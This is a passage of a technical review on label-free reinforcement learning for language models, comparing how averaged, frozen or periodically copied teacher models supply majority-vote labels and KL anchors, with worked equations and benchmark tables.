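The left side is the student's margin and the right side is the teacher's. The teacher has only eight votes, so its margin cannot exceed 8. The teacher can overturn the student's preference only when the student's margin is less than 8, and it can at most tie a margin of exactly 8. The table shows this for a teacher that answers "12" in all eight rollouts.

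| Student's votes for "15" and "12" | Student's margin | Pooled votes for "15" and "12" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 and 11 | 2 | 13 and 19 | 12 |
| 15 and 9 | 6 | 15 and 17 | 12 |
| 16 and 8 | 8 | 16 and 16 | tie |
| 17 and 7 | 10 | 17 and 15 | 15 |

A unanimous teacher is the most favourable case, but in the earlier example the teacher's votes split five to three for "12" and the student's split five to three for "15". With 24 student rollouts, the student casts 15 votes for "15" and 9 for "12". Adding the teacher's votes makes it 18 to 14, so the label is "15". M-GRPO then assigns the same advantages as the student's vote alone would, +0.77 for "15" and −1.29 for "12", whereas Co-rewarding-II assigns advantages with the opposite signs.

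Since the student casts three times as many votes, the teacher's preference for a different answer must be more than three times as strong for that answer to win. If there are only two possible answers, the student's most common answer will usually win once the student gives it more than two-thirds of the time, even if every teacher vote goes to the other one.

M-GRPO and Co-rewarding-II differ most when between two-thirds and all of the student's rollouts agree. Suppose the student answers "15" in 19 of 24 rollouts while the teacher always answers "12". In M-GRPO's pooled vote, "15" wins 19 to 13, and each of the student's five "12" rollouts gets an advantage of −1.95. Under Co-rewarding-II, the teacher alone would choose the label, and each of those five would get +1.95. M-GRPO therefore speeds up the student's drift at a stage when Co-rewarding-II would still oppose it.

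Pooling has advantages too. When the student has improved, its new answers affect the label at once, before the running average catches up. The extra votes also make the label less noisy, at least while the two models mostly agree. Whether these advantages outweigh the drawbacks probably depends on how far the teacher's share could be raised before its outdated answers made the label worse. Bai and colleagues keep that share at a quarter throughout.

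### Filtering out overconfident rollouts

M-GRPO's second safeguard acts before the vote. Bai and colleagues observed that the entropy of the student's outputs drops sharply early in majority-vote training. They remove rollouts with unusually low entropy from the pool because they regard it as a sign of premature confidence.

For each question, the program calculates the entropy of all 32 rollouts and finds the first and third quartiles, Q₁ and Q₃. A quarter of the values lie below Q₁ and a quarter above Q₃, and the distance between the two is the interquartile range. The program drops every rollout whose entropy is below

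T = Q₁ − 0.75 · (Q₃ − Q₁)

For example, if Q₁ is 0.30 and Q₃ is 0.50, the threshold is 0.15. A simpler rule that always removed the lowest tenth would discard three rollouts per question, even when none had unusually low confidence. The quartile rule removes only outliers, and its threshold adjusts to how confident the rollouts are overall on each question.

Filtering can change which answer wins the vote. In the last row of the table above, the student's 17 votes for "15" beat a combined 15 for "12". If the filter removes three of the "15" rollouts for low entropy, the count becomes 14 to 15 and the label switches to "12". The limit of 8 votes therefore applies to the student's margin after filtering. The filter can remove at most about a quarter of the pool, because it only drops rollouts below the first quartile. It may also remove some of the teacher's rollouts, which would further reduce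 the teacher's influence on the vote.

Student rollouts that fail the filter are left out of both the vote and the update, so they receive neither reward nor punishment. This stops training from reinforcing overconfident answers in those rollouts, but doesn't make the answers less likely.

The rule also depends only on how the rollouts' entropies compare with one another. If every rollout's entropy halves, Q₁, Q₃ and T halve too, and the filter keeps the same rollouts. It can therefore remove a few overconfident rollouts from a varied group, but it cannot detect that the whole group has become overconfident, as happens when a student approaches collapse.

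### One copy in two roles

Co-rewarding-II uses its averaged copy both to supply the labels and to serve as the KL anchor, the model the student is penalized for moving away from. Zhang and colleagues chose this arrangement to avoid using another model, but it makes their experiments harder to interpret.

The KL penalty is a second route by which the teacher affects the student. For each token that the student samples, GRPO estimates the penalty as

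w − log w − 1

where w is the teacher's probability for the token divided by the student's. The gradient of this expression contains the factor 1 − w. If the student uses a token more readily than the teacher does, w is below 1 and training lowers the token's probability. If the student uses it less readily, training raises it. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, note that on average this is the gradient of KL(teacher ‖ student), so it pulls the student towards the teacher's whole distribution over next tokens.

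In the example with "12" and "15", the penalty draws the student towards the teacher's five-to-three mixture of the two answers, while the reward draws it towards answering "12" every time. The penalty still acts when the student answers "15" in all eight rollouts, but with β at 0.001, its push against an overused token is at most a thousandth of the push from an advantage of 1.

Freezing the copy therefore stops the labels from improving and keeps the anchor at the starting model. If the copy moves, the labels can improve, but the anchor follows the student, so the penalty no longer limits how far the student can move from the starting model in total. Zhang and colleagues found that Co-rewarding-II generally did worse with a frozen copy, but that result alone doesn't show how much of the difference came from stale labels and how much from the fixed anchor. Their separate measurements of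 label accuracy do suggest that the labels matter.

Zhang and Ba's equations give a sense of how the anchor's movement affects training. They treat the KL penalty as a spring between the student's weights and the averaged weights, and assume that the reward gradient g stays constant for many steps. Let ε be the learning rate and F the sensitivity of the student's outputs to a change of weights in a given direction. The distance between student and anchor then settles at a fixed value, and from there on the student moves at a speed per step of

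εg · (1 − α) / (1 − α + εβF)

Without any penalty, the speed would be εg. With a frozen anchor (α = 1), the speed eventually falls to zero because the penalty's pull grows until it balances the gradient. With a moving anchor, the penalty slows the student but never stops it. For example, if εβF is 0.01, a decay of α = 0.99 halves the speed, and α = 0.999 reduces it to about 9%.

These equations also indicate when the confound can be serious. A frozen anchor needs roughly 1/(εβF) steps to restrain the student noticeably, and Zhang and colleagues' runs last at most about 330 steps. If εβF is far below 1/330, the anchor will hardly affect the student during the run, whether it moves or not. This is plausible because β is small, but F is unknown, and this simple model leaves out the gradient rescaling done by Zhang and colleagues' optimiser.

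Some direct evidence suggests that moving the anchor can matter. Zhang and Ba replaced GRPO's fixed anchor with a running average of the student but did not use the average to produce labels. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 53.9% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, compared with 50.8% for ordinary GRPO. Part of that gain comes from a new way of estimating the KL penalty. In a separate comparison on mathematics, the averaged anchor improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of at least one success in several attempts. Some of the benefit of updating the copy in Co-rewarding-II could therefore come from the anchor.

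A cleaner experiment would set the KL coefficient β to zero in both the frozen and the moving version, so that the copy only supplied labels. Another option is to keep the starting model as a fixed anchor and use a separate averaged copy for the votes, which requires storing a third model. For M-GRPO, Bai and colleagues report a KL coefficient of 0.005 but do not name the anchor, so it is unclear whether their averaged model both supplies labels and serves as the anchor.

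### Computing cost

Co-rewarding-II needs no second optimiser because the teacher receives no gradients. It also needs no more sets of weights than GRPO with a KL penalty, which already stores a reference model. Compared with training without the penalty, it adds one full copy of the weights, which takes 16 gigabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. The running average may need a more precise number format, because a decay of 0.9999 closes only a ten-thousandth of the gap between teacher and student at each update, and a 16-bit format would round many changes that small to zero.

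Generating text is the larger source of computational overhead. A teacher has to write its own responses one token at a time, whereas an ordinary reference model only has to score the student's finished responses and can process all the tokens of a response in parallel. With 128 questions and eight teacher rollouts each, Co-rewarding-II generates 1,024 extra responses per step, doubling the number of rollouts. At the limit of 3,072 tokens per response, this could add about three million tokens to every step. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on four H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

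M-GRPO adds one teacher rollout for every three student rollouts. If the total stays at 32 per question, it generates no more text than majority voting with 32 student rollouts, but the student learns from 24 responses instead of 32.

A fair comparison should give majority voting extra votes from the student to match the compute used by the teacher. Wang and colleagues did this by giving every method 32 responses per question, 16 for updating the student and 16 only for building the label. Across four models, Co-rewarding with a teacher averaged 0 to 0.7 points higher than majority voting over eight benchmarks. This is a small gain for the added complexity, though the test was not designed to show the teacher's main benefit. Each run made only one pass through the data, and Wang and colleagues used labelled validation questions to choose the best checkpoint, so a collapse late in training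 would have had little effect on a student's score.

### Adding rephrased questions

Co-rewarding-III combines the slow teacher with a second version of every question. Before training, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, rewords each question and changes its setting but keeps the mathematics and the answer the same. For example, a problem about a worker who loses pay for days off becomes one about a contractor who pays fines for delays. The student and teacher each answer both versions eight times, which makes 32 responses per pair of questions. The teacher's vote on each version labels the student's answers to the other. This makes a mistake that depends on a particular wording less likely to earn a reward, but a constant answer such as "1" fits both versions equally well. The method also relies on a capable rewriter from outside the training loop. In tests on the 7,500 MATH training questions,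 Qwen3-32B produced 7,498 successful rewrites and Qwen3-1.7B only 2,060.

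## What the update rate sets: memory, lag and the weight of the starting model

The decay α is the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps at each update, and the update rate 1 − α is the share it takes from the student. Small differences in decay have a large effect over many updates. After 300 updates, the starting weights make up about 5% of the teacher's weights with a decay of 0.99 and about 97% with a decay of 0.9999.

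### Weights on past students

The averaging rule defines each teacher in terms of the one before. Substituting the rule into itself, back to the first step, gives a weighted sum of every student so far:

teacherₜ = (1 − α) · [studentₜ + α · studentₜ₋₁ + α² · studentₜ₋₂ + … + αᵗ⁻¹ · student₁] + αᵗ · start

The weights add up to 1. With α = 0.99, the current student makes up 1% of the teacher and the student from 100 steps ago makes up 0.37%. After 100 steps, the starting model still makes up 37%.

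A past student's weight in the teacher halves after about ln 2/(1 − α) steps (the half-life) and falls to 1/e, or 37%, of its original value after about 1/(1 − α) steps (the time constant).

To find the lag, suppose that the student's weights move by the same amount at every step. The teacher eventually moves at the same speed, some distance behind. A student that is j steps old has weight (1 − α)αʲ, so the average age is

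lag = Σⱼ j · (1 − α)αʲ = α/(1 − α) steps

The teacher starts as a copy of the student, so the lag begins at zero. After t steps it is (1 − αᵗ) · α/(1 − α), which approaches the eventual lag of α/(1 − α) as t grows.

| Decay α | Half-life (steps) | Eventual lag (steps) | Lag after 300 steps | Start's weight after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 | 94 | 5% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 | 259 | 74% |
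| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 9,999 | 296 | 97% |

In a run of 300 steps, the eventual lag is a useful guide only for the first row, because with the slower teachers the run ends long before the lag settles.

Zhang and Ba define lag as a distance, the student's weights minus the averaged weights. Their equations include the pull of the KL penalty when the average is also the anchor, as in Co-rewarding-II. With a steady gradient, the distance settles at εg/(1 − α + εβF), in the symbols used earlier for the moving anchor. Dividing it by the student's speed gives 1/(1 − α) steps, one more than α/(1 − α) because their average uses the student's weights from before each update. A stronger penalty slows the student and shortens the distance in the same proportion, so the teacher stays the same number of steps behind. By the same equations, the distance should oscillate if εβF exceeds α and grow without limit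 if εβF exceeds 1 + α. At a decay of 0.99, both thresholds are far above the 0.01 used in the earlier example.

### How often the update runs

To convert a decay into a half-life in steps, we need to know how often the program applies it. Zhang and Ba got their best results with a decay of 0.99 applied every ten steps, which gives a half-life of about 690 steps, almost the same as a decay of 0.999 applied at every step. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.algorithms.ema.ema* avoids the ambiguity by letting users set a half-life, such as 1,000 batches, and an update interval.

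The term "momentum" can also mislead, because sources define it in opposite ways. Bai and colleagues use "momentum coefficient" for the share of its old weights that the teacher keeps, and their example value is 0.99. In MMPretrain, a software library for image models, "momentum" is the share of new weights, so the same teacher would have a momentum of 0.01.

A periodic copy is simpler to describe. The teacher stays fixed for T steps and then becomes a copy of the current student, so its lag climbs from 0 to T, drops back to 0, and averages T/2. It has the same mean lag as a running average when

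T = 2α/(1 − α)

which is 198 steps for a decay of 0.99 and 1,998 for 0.999. The two teachers still differ in what they contain. The first replacement removes the starting model from a periodic copy entirely, while a running average with a decay of 0.99 still gives it a weight of 14% after 198 steps.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes an option that replaces the reference model with averaged weights, by default every 400 steps. With that default, the wait between replacements adds about 200 steps, on average, to the lag that weight averaging already causes.

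### The schedule in Co-rewarding-II

Zhang and colleagues raise the decay from 0.99 to 0.9999 along a cosine curve. If K is the number of steps in the run, the update rate at step k is

1 − α = 0.0001 + 0.0099 · (1 + cos(πk/K))/2

The curve is symmetric, so the mean rate is halfway between the two ends, at 0.00505. Over 300 steps the rates sum to about 1.5. The starting model's final weight is the product of all the decays, which is close to e raised to minus that sum, or 22%. Shorter runs leave more of the starting model in place:

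| Training set | Steps | Sum of update rates | Start's weight in the final teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS | 100–130 | 0.50–0.65 | 61–52% |
| MATH | 170–220 | 0.85–1.11 | 42–33% |
| DAPO-14k | 300–330 | 1.51–1.66 | 22–19% |

These figures assume one update per step and a curve that spans the whole run.

Most of the updating happens early. In a 300-step run, students from the first 150 steps make up about 53% of the final teacher, while those from the last 150 make up about 25%. Students from the last 50 steps contribute less than 2%. If the student moves steadily, the teacher lags it by about 90 steps at the midpoint and about 208 at the end.

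Zhang and colleagues increase the student's learning rate gradually over the first tenth of the run, so the student probably does not change at a steady rate. The teacher updates fastest during those 30 steps, while the student is still close to where it began. The starting model and these early students together account for about 30% of the final teacher.

The formula printed in Zhang and colleagues' paper omits the 0.0001 in the equation above, so its decay starts at 0.9901 and ends at exactly 1. This leaves some doubt about which version they ran, but the difference hardly matters because it changes the starting model's final weight by less than one percentage point.

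The other detail is that the pseudo-code places the teacher's update inside the loop over questions, which, taken literally, means 128 updates per step. At the initial decay of 0.99, the teacher would keep only 28% of its weights from one step to the next, and after four steps less than 1% of the starting model would remain. At the final decay of 0.9999, the time constant would be 78 steps instead of 10,000. One update per step is still the more likely reading, but confirming it requires checking the code that Zhang and colleagues released.

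On the likely reading, errors that the student picks up late in a run barely affect the labels. That helps explain why Co-rewarding-II is stable over 300 steps, but the protection depends on the run's length. If the same cosine curve covered 3,000 steps, the rates would sum to about 15, and the starting model's final weight would be less than one in a million.

### Gains and errors enter at the same rate

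The averaging rule applies equally to every change in the student, whether it is a newly learned method or a habit of boxing "0". If the student changes and stays changed, the teacher has absorbed a share 1 − αⁿ of the change after n steps, where α is the decay. After 69 steps, that share is half with a decay of 0.99 but only 7% with a decay of 0.999.

A faster update rate therefore brings both the student's latest gains and its latest errors into the labels sooner. The teacher filters changes only by how long they last. If the student makes an error for ten steps and then recovers, a teacher with a decay of 0.99 absorbs at most 10% of it, and one with a decay of 0.999 absorbs at most 1%. A lasting error still reaches the labels eventually, which is the Dual Student objection.

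A periodic copy either misses a short-lived error or includes all of it. If the copy is replaced every 198 steps, an error that lasts ten steps has about a one in twenty chance of being present when the copy is made. If it is present, it affects the labels for the next 198 steps.

A similar trade-off appears where the slow copy supplies no labels. In *RLP*, Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write a short passage of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The reward is the log-probability that the model gives the true token after reasoning, minus the log-probability that an averaged copy of the model gives it without reasoning. They update the copy after every step with a decay of 0.999. They argue that the current model would drift too far from a frozen copy, while a copy with no lag would shrink the difference towards zero and invite degenerate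 strategies. The danger of having no lag is milder here than in majority voting, because the true next token comes from the text and the model cannot change it.

### Lag and noise reduction

Raising the decay makes the teacher lag further behind the student and smooths out more of the random movement between steps. This smoothing made Mean Teacher's averaged model more accurate than its student. The two effects are easy to confuse, but lag keeps the student's recent errors out of the labels, while smoothing can improve the labels even when training is not about to collapse.

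In *EMA Without the Lag*, Block and Zhang (2025) analyse the two effects separately for supervised fine-tuning, where a language model learns to imitate example responses. They point out that a language model generates each token from its earlier ones, so small errors can build up over a long response. Random movement of the weights can then make response quality swing widely even when the training loss is low. A teacher that generates thousands of tokens before its boxed answer is probably just as sensitive to this movement.

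In their simplified model, the weights drift towards a best value at a rate a while random kicks of variance s² disturb them. Let d be the starting distance from the best value and T the training time. For a single weight, the expected squared error of a plain average over the whole run is at most

s²/(a²T) + d²/(a²T²)

The first term is the remaining noise and the second is the influence of the starting model. The latest student's starting error disappears exponentially fast, but at a fixed learning rate its noise never does. The average therefore has lower error than the latest student in a long run, but can have much higher error in a short one. Block and Zhang also prove a lower bound on the average's error in short runs. When aT is 0.05, the average still has at least 81% of its initial squared error, because it has barely moved from the starting point.

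A running average with a fixed decay forgets the start sooner than a plain average does, but its noise stops shrinking once the run is much longer than the time constant. If the student's random deviations were independent from step to step, the average would reduce their typical size by a factor of

√((1 − α)/(1 + α))

or to 7% of the original at α = 0.99. In practice each student starts from the previous one, so a deviation persists for a while. With a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next, the remaining noise is about 30%. A periodic copy with the same mean lag keeps all of the noise, since it is just one past student.

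Block and Zhang's method, BEMA, removes much of the lag and keeps the smoothing. It adds to the running average a fraction of the student's total movement since the start:

corrected average = average + c · (student − start)

where c shrinks during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B and tested it on reading comprehension, school mathematics and high-school subjects. The ordinary average reduced the loss more slowly than unaveraged training at first, but ended with a lower test loss. The corrected average improved faster than either and scored higher on the tests. When Block and Zhang made the correction too strong, accuracy on the reading questions collapsed.

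These results show that smoothing does not require a long lag. That is useful for producing a better final model, but a label-free teacher needs some lag as protection against the student's errors. A corrected average would probably give more accurate labels while the student was training well, but it would also pick up those errors sooner.

### Averaging weights and pooling votes

All eight of the teacher's rollouts come from a single network with averaged weights, so a 22% weight on the starting model does not mean that 22% of the votes match what the starting model would produce. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would usually produce nonsense. Zhang and Ba suggest that it works here partly because the networks share a starting point. Networks with a common origin can often be joined by a straight line in weight space along which performance stays good, a property known as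 linear mode connectivity.

The difference can change a label. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, "12" and "15". Students that make up 75% of the teacher's weight answer "12" in 80% of their rollouts, and recent students that make up the other 25% answer "15" in 99.9% of theirs. Pooling their rollouts in a 75:25 ratio would give "12" about 60% of the votes.

To estimate what the averaged network does, assume that its scores for the two answers change in proportion to its weights. Block and Zhang cite evidence that fine-tuning is roughly linear in this sense. The network then averages the students' log-odds for "12" over "15", which are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the older students and ln(0.001/0.999) = −6.91 for the recent ones:

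0.75 × 1.39 + 0.25 × (−6.91) = −0.69

This gives "12" a probability of 33%, so the label will usually be "15". Recent students have only a quarter of the weight, but they decide the vote because they are much more confident. The calculation is rough, since it treats the answer as one choice and ignores the reasoning that comes before it. But it suggests that an overconfident student, which majority voting tends to produce, can influence an averaged teacher by more than its share of the weights.

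### Fast first or slow first

Co-rewarding-II updates its teacher quickly at first and slowly later, as Mean Teacher, BYOL and DINO do. This schedule suits label-free training because the student usually makes its largest gains early, while its votes are still reliable, and collapse usually comes later, when the teacher is barely changing.

Other software goes much further in the same direction. Ai2's *Source code for fme.core.ema*, written for a climate emulator, has an option that sets the decay after n updates to the smaller of a chosen maximum and

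(1 + n)/(10 + n)

The decay starts at 0.1 and takes 890 updates to reach 0.99. After ten updates, the starting model's weight is down to about 0.001%, and from then on the average lags by roughly a tenth of the updates so far. Block and Zhang use a similar rule, in which the share of new weights shrinks as a power of the number of steps. Forgetting the starting model this quickly makes sense for a network that begins with random weights, but less so for a label-free teacher, whose pretrained starting model predates any collapse.

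The order can also be reversed, with the teacher held fixed at first and updated later. The option in Hugging Face's documentation has a setting that keeps the reference model fixed for a number of steps before the first update, though the default is no wait. If the teacher supplied the labels, this delay would let the student learn from the original model's votes before its own changes could affect them. But the teacher would start following the student later in training, closer to the point where majority-vote students collapse. A delay followed by a rising decay would avoid some of that risk but leave less time for the student's gains to improve the labels.

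### Updates too small to store

A 16-bit format can lose the teacher's updates when they are small compared with the spacing between the values it can store. For example, bfloat16 has only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values near 0.02, a plausible size for a language model weight, are about 0.00012 apart. With ordinary rounding, a change of less than half that, about 0.00006, leaves the weight as it was.

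Zhang and colleagues use a learning rate of 0.000003 with AdamW, an optimiser that typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per step. After 300 steps in one direction, the student's weight would be about 0.0009 from its starting value. With a decay of 0.99, the teacher should move by 1% of that gap, or 0.000009, which is about seven times too small to register. With a decay of 0.9999, the movement is nearly 700 times too small. The lost changes do not accumulate, because each update starts from the same rounded value. Only the smallest weights of a teacher stored this way would change, whatever its nominal decay.

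A 32-bit format solves the problem because its values near 0.02 are only about 0.000000002 apart. fairseq, a library for training language and translation models, has an option to store the average in 32 bits when the model uses 16. The option is off by default, even though the default decay is 0.9999. Updating less often also helps. A decay of 0.99 every ten steps gives nearly the same half-life as 0.999 at every step, but each change is about ten times larger.

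Rounding does not seem to have frozen the teacher in Co-rewarding-II. The teacher's labels became more accurate during training, while labels from a deliberately frozen teacher stayed about as accurate as at the start. Anyone writing a new implementation can check for this fault by comparing the teacher's weights with the starting model's after a few dozen steps.

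## Measured effects of a faster, slower or frozen teacher

Few experiments in label-free training change only the teacher's update rule. Zhang and colleagues came closest when they compared Co-rewarding-II with a version whose teacher keeps its starting weights throughout. Lagged copies are also used in self-distillation, where the copy is given extra information and corrects the student token by token. In 2026 several groups compared frozen, averaged and up-to-date copies in that setting.

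### Co-rewarding-II with a frozen teacher

Both versions take a vote among eight teacher rollouts and update the student in the same way. The table gives accuracy in % after training on DAPO-14k, the roughly 14,100 English questions in the DAPO set. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged | Qwen3-8B-Base, frozen | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, frozen |
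|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 80.6 | 78.0 | 49.8 | 45.0 |
| GSM8K | 94.01 | 88.40 | 78.62 | 76.72 |
| AMC | 54.37 | 51.66 | 19.73 | 17.92 |
| AIME24 | 16.35 | 15.94 | 8.02 | 8.02 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.66 | 30.62 | 10.43 | 10.05 |
| CRUX | 67.12 | 63.75 | 32.25 | 30.63 |
| IFEval | 53.31 | 52.48 | 51.92 | 51.33 |
| MMLU-Pro | 59.83 | 58.01 | 34.46 | 33.94 |

The averaged teacher also did better when Zhang and colleagues trained on MATH. Across both training sets, both models and all eight benchmarks, it led in 29 of 32 comparisons, tied one and lost two. On the four mathematics benchmarks, its average lead was 2.8 points for Qwen and 2.1 for Llama after training on DAPO-14k, and 1.8 and 1.3 after training on MATH. The DAPO-14k runs lasted 300 to 330 steps, compared with 170 to 220 for MATH, so the student had more time to surpass a frozen teacher. The DAPO-14k questions are also harder,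 which may matter as much.

Zhang and colleagues report one score per setting, with no repeated runs. In the five-seed test of Co-rewarding described earlier, the standard deviation was 0.76 points, so two single runs could easily differ by a point by chance. The four leads here, averaged over eight benchmarks, are between 1.5 and 2.3 points. Chance could account for part of any one lead, but it is unlikely to explain all four.

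The Qwen student trained on true answers reached 86.6% on MATH500 and 61.75% on AMC. Replacing the frozen teacher with an averaged one closed a little under a third of the gap to those scores. But on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, both label-free students beat the one trained on true answers, which scored 87.19%.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the labels with the true answers during training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the frozen teacher's labels stayed around 25% correct, while the averaged teacher's labels improved steadily. The accuracy of labels from the student's own vote fell to near zero. The frozen teacher's steady accuracy is expected, because a frozen model votes in much the same way on each of the roughly three passes through the data. The amount a student can learn from a frozen teacher is more surprising. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH500 before training with one and 78.0%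 after.

Neither the frozen teacher's labels nor its students collapsed. Over 300 steps, stability therefore required only that the labels come from a source other than the current student, and averaging improved the quality of those labels. The Qwen student with a frozen teacher beat the pre-collapse scores of its majority-vote counterpart on six of the eight benchmarks, including AIME24 (15.94% against 11.25%). It scored lower on MATH500 and on GSM8K (88.40% against 91.66% on the latter).

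The obvious missing experiment is a sweep over the decay α. Zhang and colleagues tested a frozen teacher, a teacher whose decay followed one schedule from 0.99 to 0.9999, and the student's own vote, which is close to a teacher with no lag. The scheduled teacher performed best, as the averaged teacher did in BYOL, but three settings are too few to locate the best decay. A decay of 0.95 might have improved the labels sooner, or it might have allowed the collapse. The frozen version also freezes the KL anchor, which may account for some of the averaged teacher's lead.

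### Copies that serve as a baseline or an anchor

As described earlier, Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue for a decay of 0.999 in RLP, which rewards reasoning that makes the next token of a text more probable. But they report no comparison of decays, so their results don't show whether a slow average works better than a faster one.

Their equations suggest that the decay makes no difference to training at all. At each position in a text, the model writes G passages of reasoning. Passage i earns the reward

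rᵢ = log p(next token, given passage i) − b

where b is the log-probability that the averaged copy gives the same token without any reasoning. The advantage is then

Aᵢ = G/(G − 1) · (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G))

Since b is the same for all G passages, it cancels when the advantages are computed. Suppose two passages lead to log-probabilities of −1 and −2. If b is −1.5, the rewards are 0.5 and −0.5, and if b is −3, they are 2 and 1. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases. Unless the code uses the rewards in a way the paper does not describe, a frozen copy, a current copy and an averaged copy would all produce the same gradient. RLP raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on mathematics and science from 30.32 to 36.03, but that gain is not evidence for a decay of 0.999.

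In their February 2026 work on EMA Policy Gradient, Zhang and Ba tested a range of decay values. They used the copy as the KL anchor and took rewards from true answers. A decay of 0.99, applied every ten steps, worked best for both directions of the KL penalty and also beat a fixed anchor.

One experiment isolated the effect of a moving anchor by training Qwen2.5-3B to use a search engine before it answers. Replacing GRPO's fixed anchor with an averaged copy of the student raised mean accuracy over seven question sets from 31.2% to 34.8%. Adding a KL estimate that compares many possible next tokens, instead of only the sampled one, raised it further to 42.3%. Changing how the anchor acted on the student therefore helped more than letting the anchor move. WARP, an earlier method that also uses an averaged anchor but penalises the response as a whole, reached only 10.6% on the same task.

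This is good evidence that an intermediate update rate works best, but for an anchor rather than a teacher that supplies the labels. An anchor that has picked up the student's errors no longer pulls the student away from them, but training against the true answers still penalises them. When the teacher supplies the labels, any errors it has picked up from the student are rewarded.

### Self-distillation with a better-informed copy

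In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes a response, and a copy of the student scores it. The copy's prompt includes extra information, such as the correct solution, a successful attempt or feedback. At every token, the copy's next-token probabilities become the student's target. The copy writes no responses and there is no vote, but as in Co-rewarding-II, the copy is built from earlier versions of the student, and researchers must choose how quickly to update it.

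Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, compared twelve rules for updating the teacher. They trained Qwen3-8B for 100 steps on 1,890 multiple-choice chemistry questions and tested it on 210 others, sampling 16 answers to each. The teacher received a successful student response to the same question when one existed. The table orders the rules by mean lag.

| Teacher | Approximate mean lag (steps) | Accuracy (%) |
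|---|---|---|
| Replaced every step | under 1 | run stopped early |
| Replaced every 2 steps | 1 | 22.5 |
| Replaced every 3 steps | 1.5 | 67.3 |
| Replaced every 4 steps | 2 | 65.6 |
| Replaced every 5 steps | 2.5 | 65.3 |
| Replaced every 8 steps | 4 | 59.6 |
| Replaced every 10 steps | 5 | 66.9 |
| Averaged, update rate 0.1 | 9 | 64.5 |
| Replaced every 20 steps | 10 | 62.9 |
| Averaged, update rate 0.04 | 24 | 71.3 |
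| Replaced every 50 steps | 25 | 75.5 |
| Frozen | 50 | 69.7 |

Training failed quickly when the teacher barely lagged behind the student. When the teacher was replaced at every step, responses grew until the run had to end, and when it was replaced every two steps, training failed around step 87. With slower updates, the pattern is much less clear. Replacing the teacher every 8 steps should have nearly the same effect as replacing it every 10, yet the scores differ by more than seven points. That gap is larger than the best rule's lead over the frozen teacher. The best rule also replaced its teacher only once before the final step, so its score depends heavily on how good the student happened to be at step 50.

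Guo and colleagues conclude that the teacher needs a period in which it stays fixed, and that its age is not what matters. Their main evidence is that replacing the teacher every 50 steps scored 75.5%, while an average with the same mean lag scored 71.3%. In a second such pair in the table, at a lag of about ten steps, the average did slightly better, with 64.5% against 62.9%. These two pairs are not enough to settle the question.

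The ranking also changed with longer training. After 300 steps, the student with a frozen teacher scored 72.5%, and the student with the 0.04 averaged teacher scored 71.3%, down from a peak of 79.8%. That second run's entropy kept rising, from about 0.7 to 3.0. The student whose teacher changed every 50 steps was the best at step 100 but fell to 0% at step 189.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested update rates of 0 (a frozen teacher), 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% per step in a similar method. In mathematics training, 1% gave the best overall results and 5% the worst, while in tool-use training the frozen teacher was best. Training on science questions gave a science score of 72.26% with the 5% rate, compared with 69.46% with the frozen teacher.

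Another experiment changed how the teacher received its updates. Updating the teacher by 5% at every step replaces about 40% of it in ten steps, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. The experiment therefore held the teacher still for ten steps and then replaced 40% of it at once. The table gives accuracy after mathematics training, on the AIME competition and averaged over five benchmarks.

| Teacher | Approximate mean lag (steps) | AIME (%) | Average (%) |
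|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | – | 32.71 | 67.43 |
| Frozen | grows throughout | 56.42 | 71.88 |
| 5% at every step | 19 | 34.38 | 65.34 |
| 40% every 10 steps | 20 | 55.00 | 71.84 |
| Full copy every 10 steps | 5 | 57.50 | 72.94 |

Two teachers with almost the same lag differ by 20 points on AIME, and the teacher with the shortest lag did best, so lag alone can't explain the results. Wang and colleagues blame small fluctuations in a teacher that is updated at every step, because the student imitates those fluctuations at every token. But if the size of the changes were the problem, jumps of 40% should be worse than steps of 5%. A more likely reason is that when the teacher is replaced only periodically, a student's error can't come back as a target until the next replacement, and by then the student may have stopped making it.

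The two groups also got different results from replacing the teacher with a full copy of the current model every ten steps. This scored about one point higher than a frozen teacher in Wang and colleagues' experiments and about three points lower in Guo and colleagues'. The groups used different tasks, and the gaps are small enough that they may be due to chance.

### When updating helps and when it hurts

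The best teacher update speed differs across other self-distillation experiments, covering almost the whole range from frozen to fast. Much of this variation seems to come from whether the student learns something the original model could not have taught it.

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training that carries a model's safe behaviour over from widely used languages to others. The frozen teacher gave the best balance of safety and general ability. The teacher has the desired behaviour from the start, so updates have little to add. An update rate of 0.01 brought a marginal gain on one safety test but reduced general ability, and a rate of 0.05 made both safety and general ability collapse.

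*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026) studies the opposite case, in which a model learns new skills from demonstrations. A frozen teacher was stable but limited the student, because it lacked the skills the student had acquired. Using the current student as the teacher made training diverge. An averaged teacher gave the best final performance.

*It Takes Two* (2026) reports the same ordering for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained to judge which private details it may share in a given situation. Using the current student as the teacher was unstable, while a fixed teacher became outdated. Among averaged teachers, an update rate of 0.01 scored 89.04 for protecting information and 68.77 for usefulness, compared with 85.21 and 64.11 at a rate of 0.001. The researchers still chose 0.001 for their main experiments because they considered it more stable.

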